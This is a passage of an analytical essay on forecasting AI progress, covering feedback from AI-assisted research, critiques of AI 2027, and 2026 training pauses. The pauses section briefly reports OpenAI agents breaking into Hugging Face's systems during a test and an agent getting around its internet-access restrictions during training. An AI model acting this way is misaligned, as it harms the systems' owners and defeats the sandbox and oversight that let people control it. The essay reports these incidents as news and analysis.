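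The process might also feed itself, with better AI producing better algorithms, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues, who include two researchers from METR, calculate how strong this feedback must be to keep progress accelerating without any growth in chips or staff. They multiply three quantities:

- *The return to research.* Algorithms and the resources devoted to research each grew about threefold a year, so they set this to 1.
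- *The effect of AI on research.* This is the percentage by which research productivity rises with each extra point on the ECI, and it is the least certain of the three.
- *The effect of algorithms on AI.* Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 (the number e) adds about 6.5 ECI points.

The product has to exceed 1. Each ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

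To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic staff had become four times as productive over that range, as they reported in a survey, each point would have added about 9 per cent to their productivity. That is below 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

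The gap between 9 and 15 per cent makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. Their paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure, and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the required productivity gain drops to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. But Ho and colleagues' comparison of models within the same family implies about 4 ECI points instead of 6.5, which raises the requirement to 25 per cent. An average since early 2025 may also understate how much the latest models help.

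Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. At 9 per cent per point, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56 per cent or so, then another 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. METR's estimate in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is therefore compatible with feedback below the critical level. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a version of the reproduction number used for epidemics. Progress can be rapid when the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. A forecaster who looks only at the trend line could therefore misjudge whether the number is above or below 1.

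The companies' own figures mostly show rapid change. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, although its own models made the ratings. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for running coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. But these figures measure how much the companies use AI, and a company can use a tool far more without getting proportionally more done. Naam's analysis also gives reason for caution, because the systems improved much more slowly on OpenAI's research tasks than METR's trend predicted. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the 4- to 8-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

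Even strong feedback may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a process before progress stalls on another. As with software releases, the work that AI cannot improve limits the total gain. Some steps also have a natural limit. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

*State of play of AI progress*, a reply to *AI 2027*, gives a practical version of this argument. It says that AI is good at optimising narrow, measurable targets, whereas research depends on messy judgements about data and expensive gambles based on hunches. It predicts that AI will help researchers without setting off a runaway process, because progress has been too closely tied to growing computing power. Its forecast of no obvious acceleration now looks doubtful, at least at Anthropic, but its claim about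 computing power has not really been tested, because computing power has kept growing.

Time also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how long it takes for a better AI system to improve research and for that research to produce the next system. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The accelerating curve in the original *AI 2027* model reaches infinity at a finite date. But training runs and experiments take time, and chip factories take much longer to build, so a curve that reaches infinity within a few years is hard to defend. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which would still bring the date of transformative AI much closer.

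### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 some companies slowed their own work even though they had the money to continue. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

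On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

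Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect a trend line. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days and all progress stops for two weeks, the horizon ends up 7 per cent lower than it would have been. After a three-month stop it would be 38 per cent lower, which is within the usual error of METR's measurements. If work then resumes at the old pace, every later milestone is delayed by the length of the pause.

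A pause by one company has even less effect on a graph of the best models, because a competitor can set the next record. But if a company finishes a model and decides not to release it, a graph of released models may level off while the company's own systems keep improving. Those systems could continue to speed up its research unless the pause also covers internal use.

A longer and wider slowdown would change the forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the speed of progress and for governments to cooperate. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the accord that six technology companies signed with him that month is voluntary. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres also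 have a strong reason to keep using them.

Past data on AI contain no long, industry-wide pause, so extrapolating from them can't show how likely one is. A pause probably becomes more likely as the metric rises, since OpenAI stopped because the systems were getting better at breaking into computers. A forecaster who expects the metric to keep rising should therefore expect more occasions on which companies or governments might decide to interrupt that rise.
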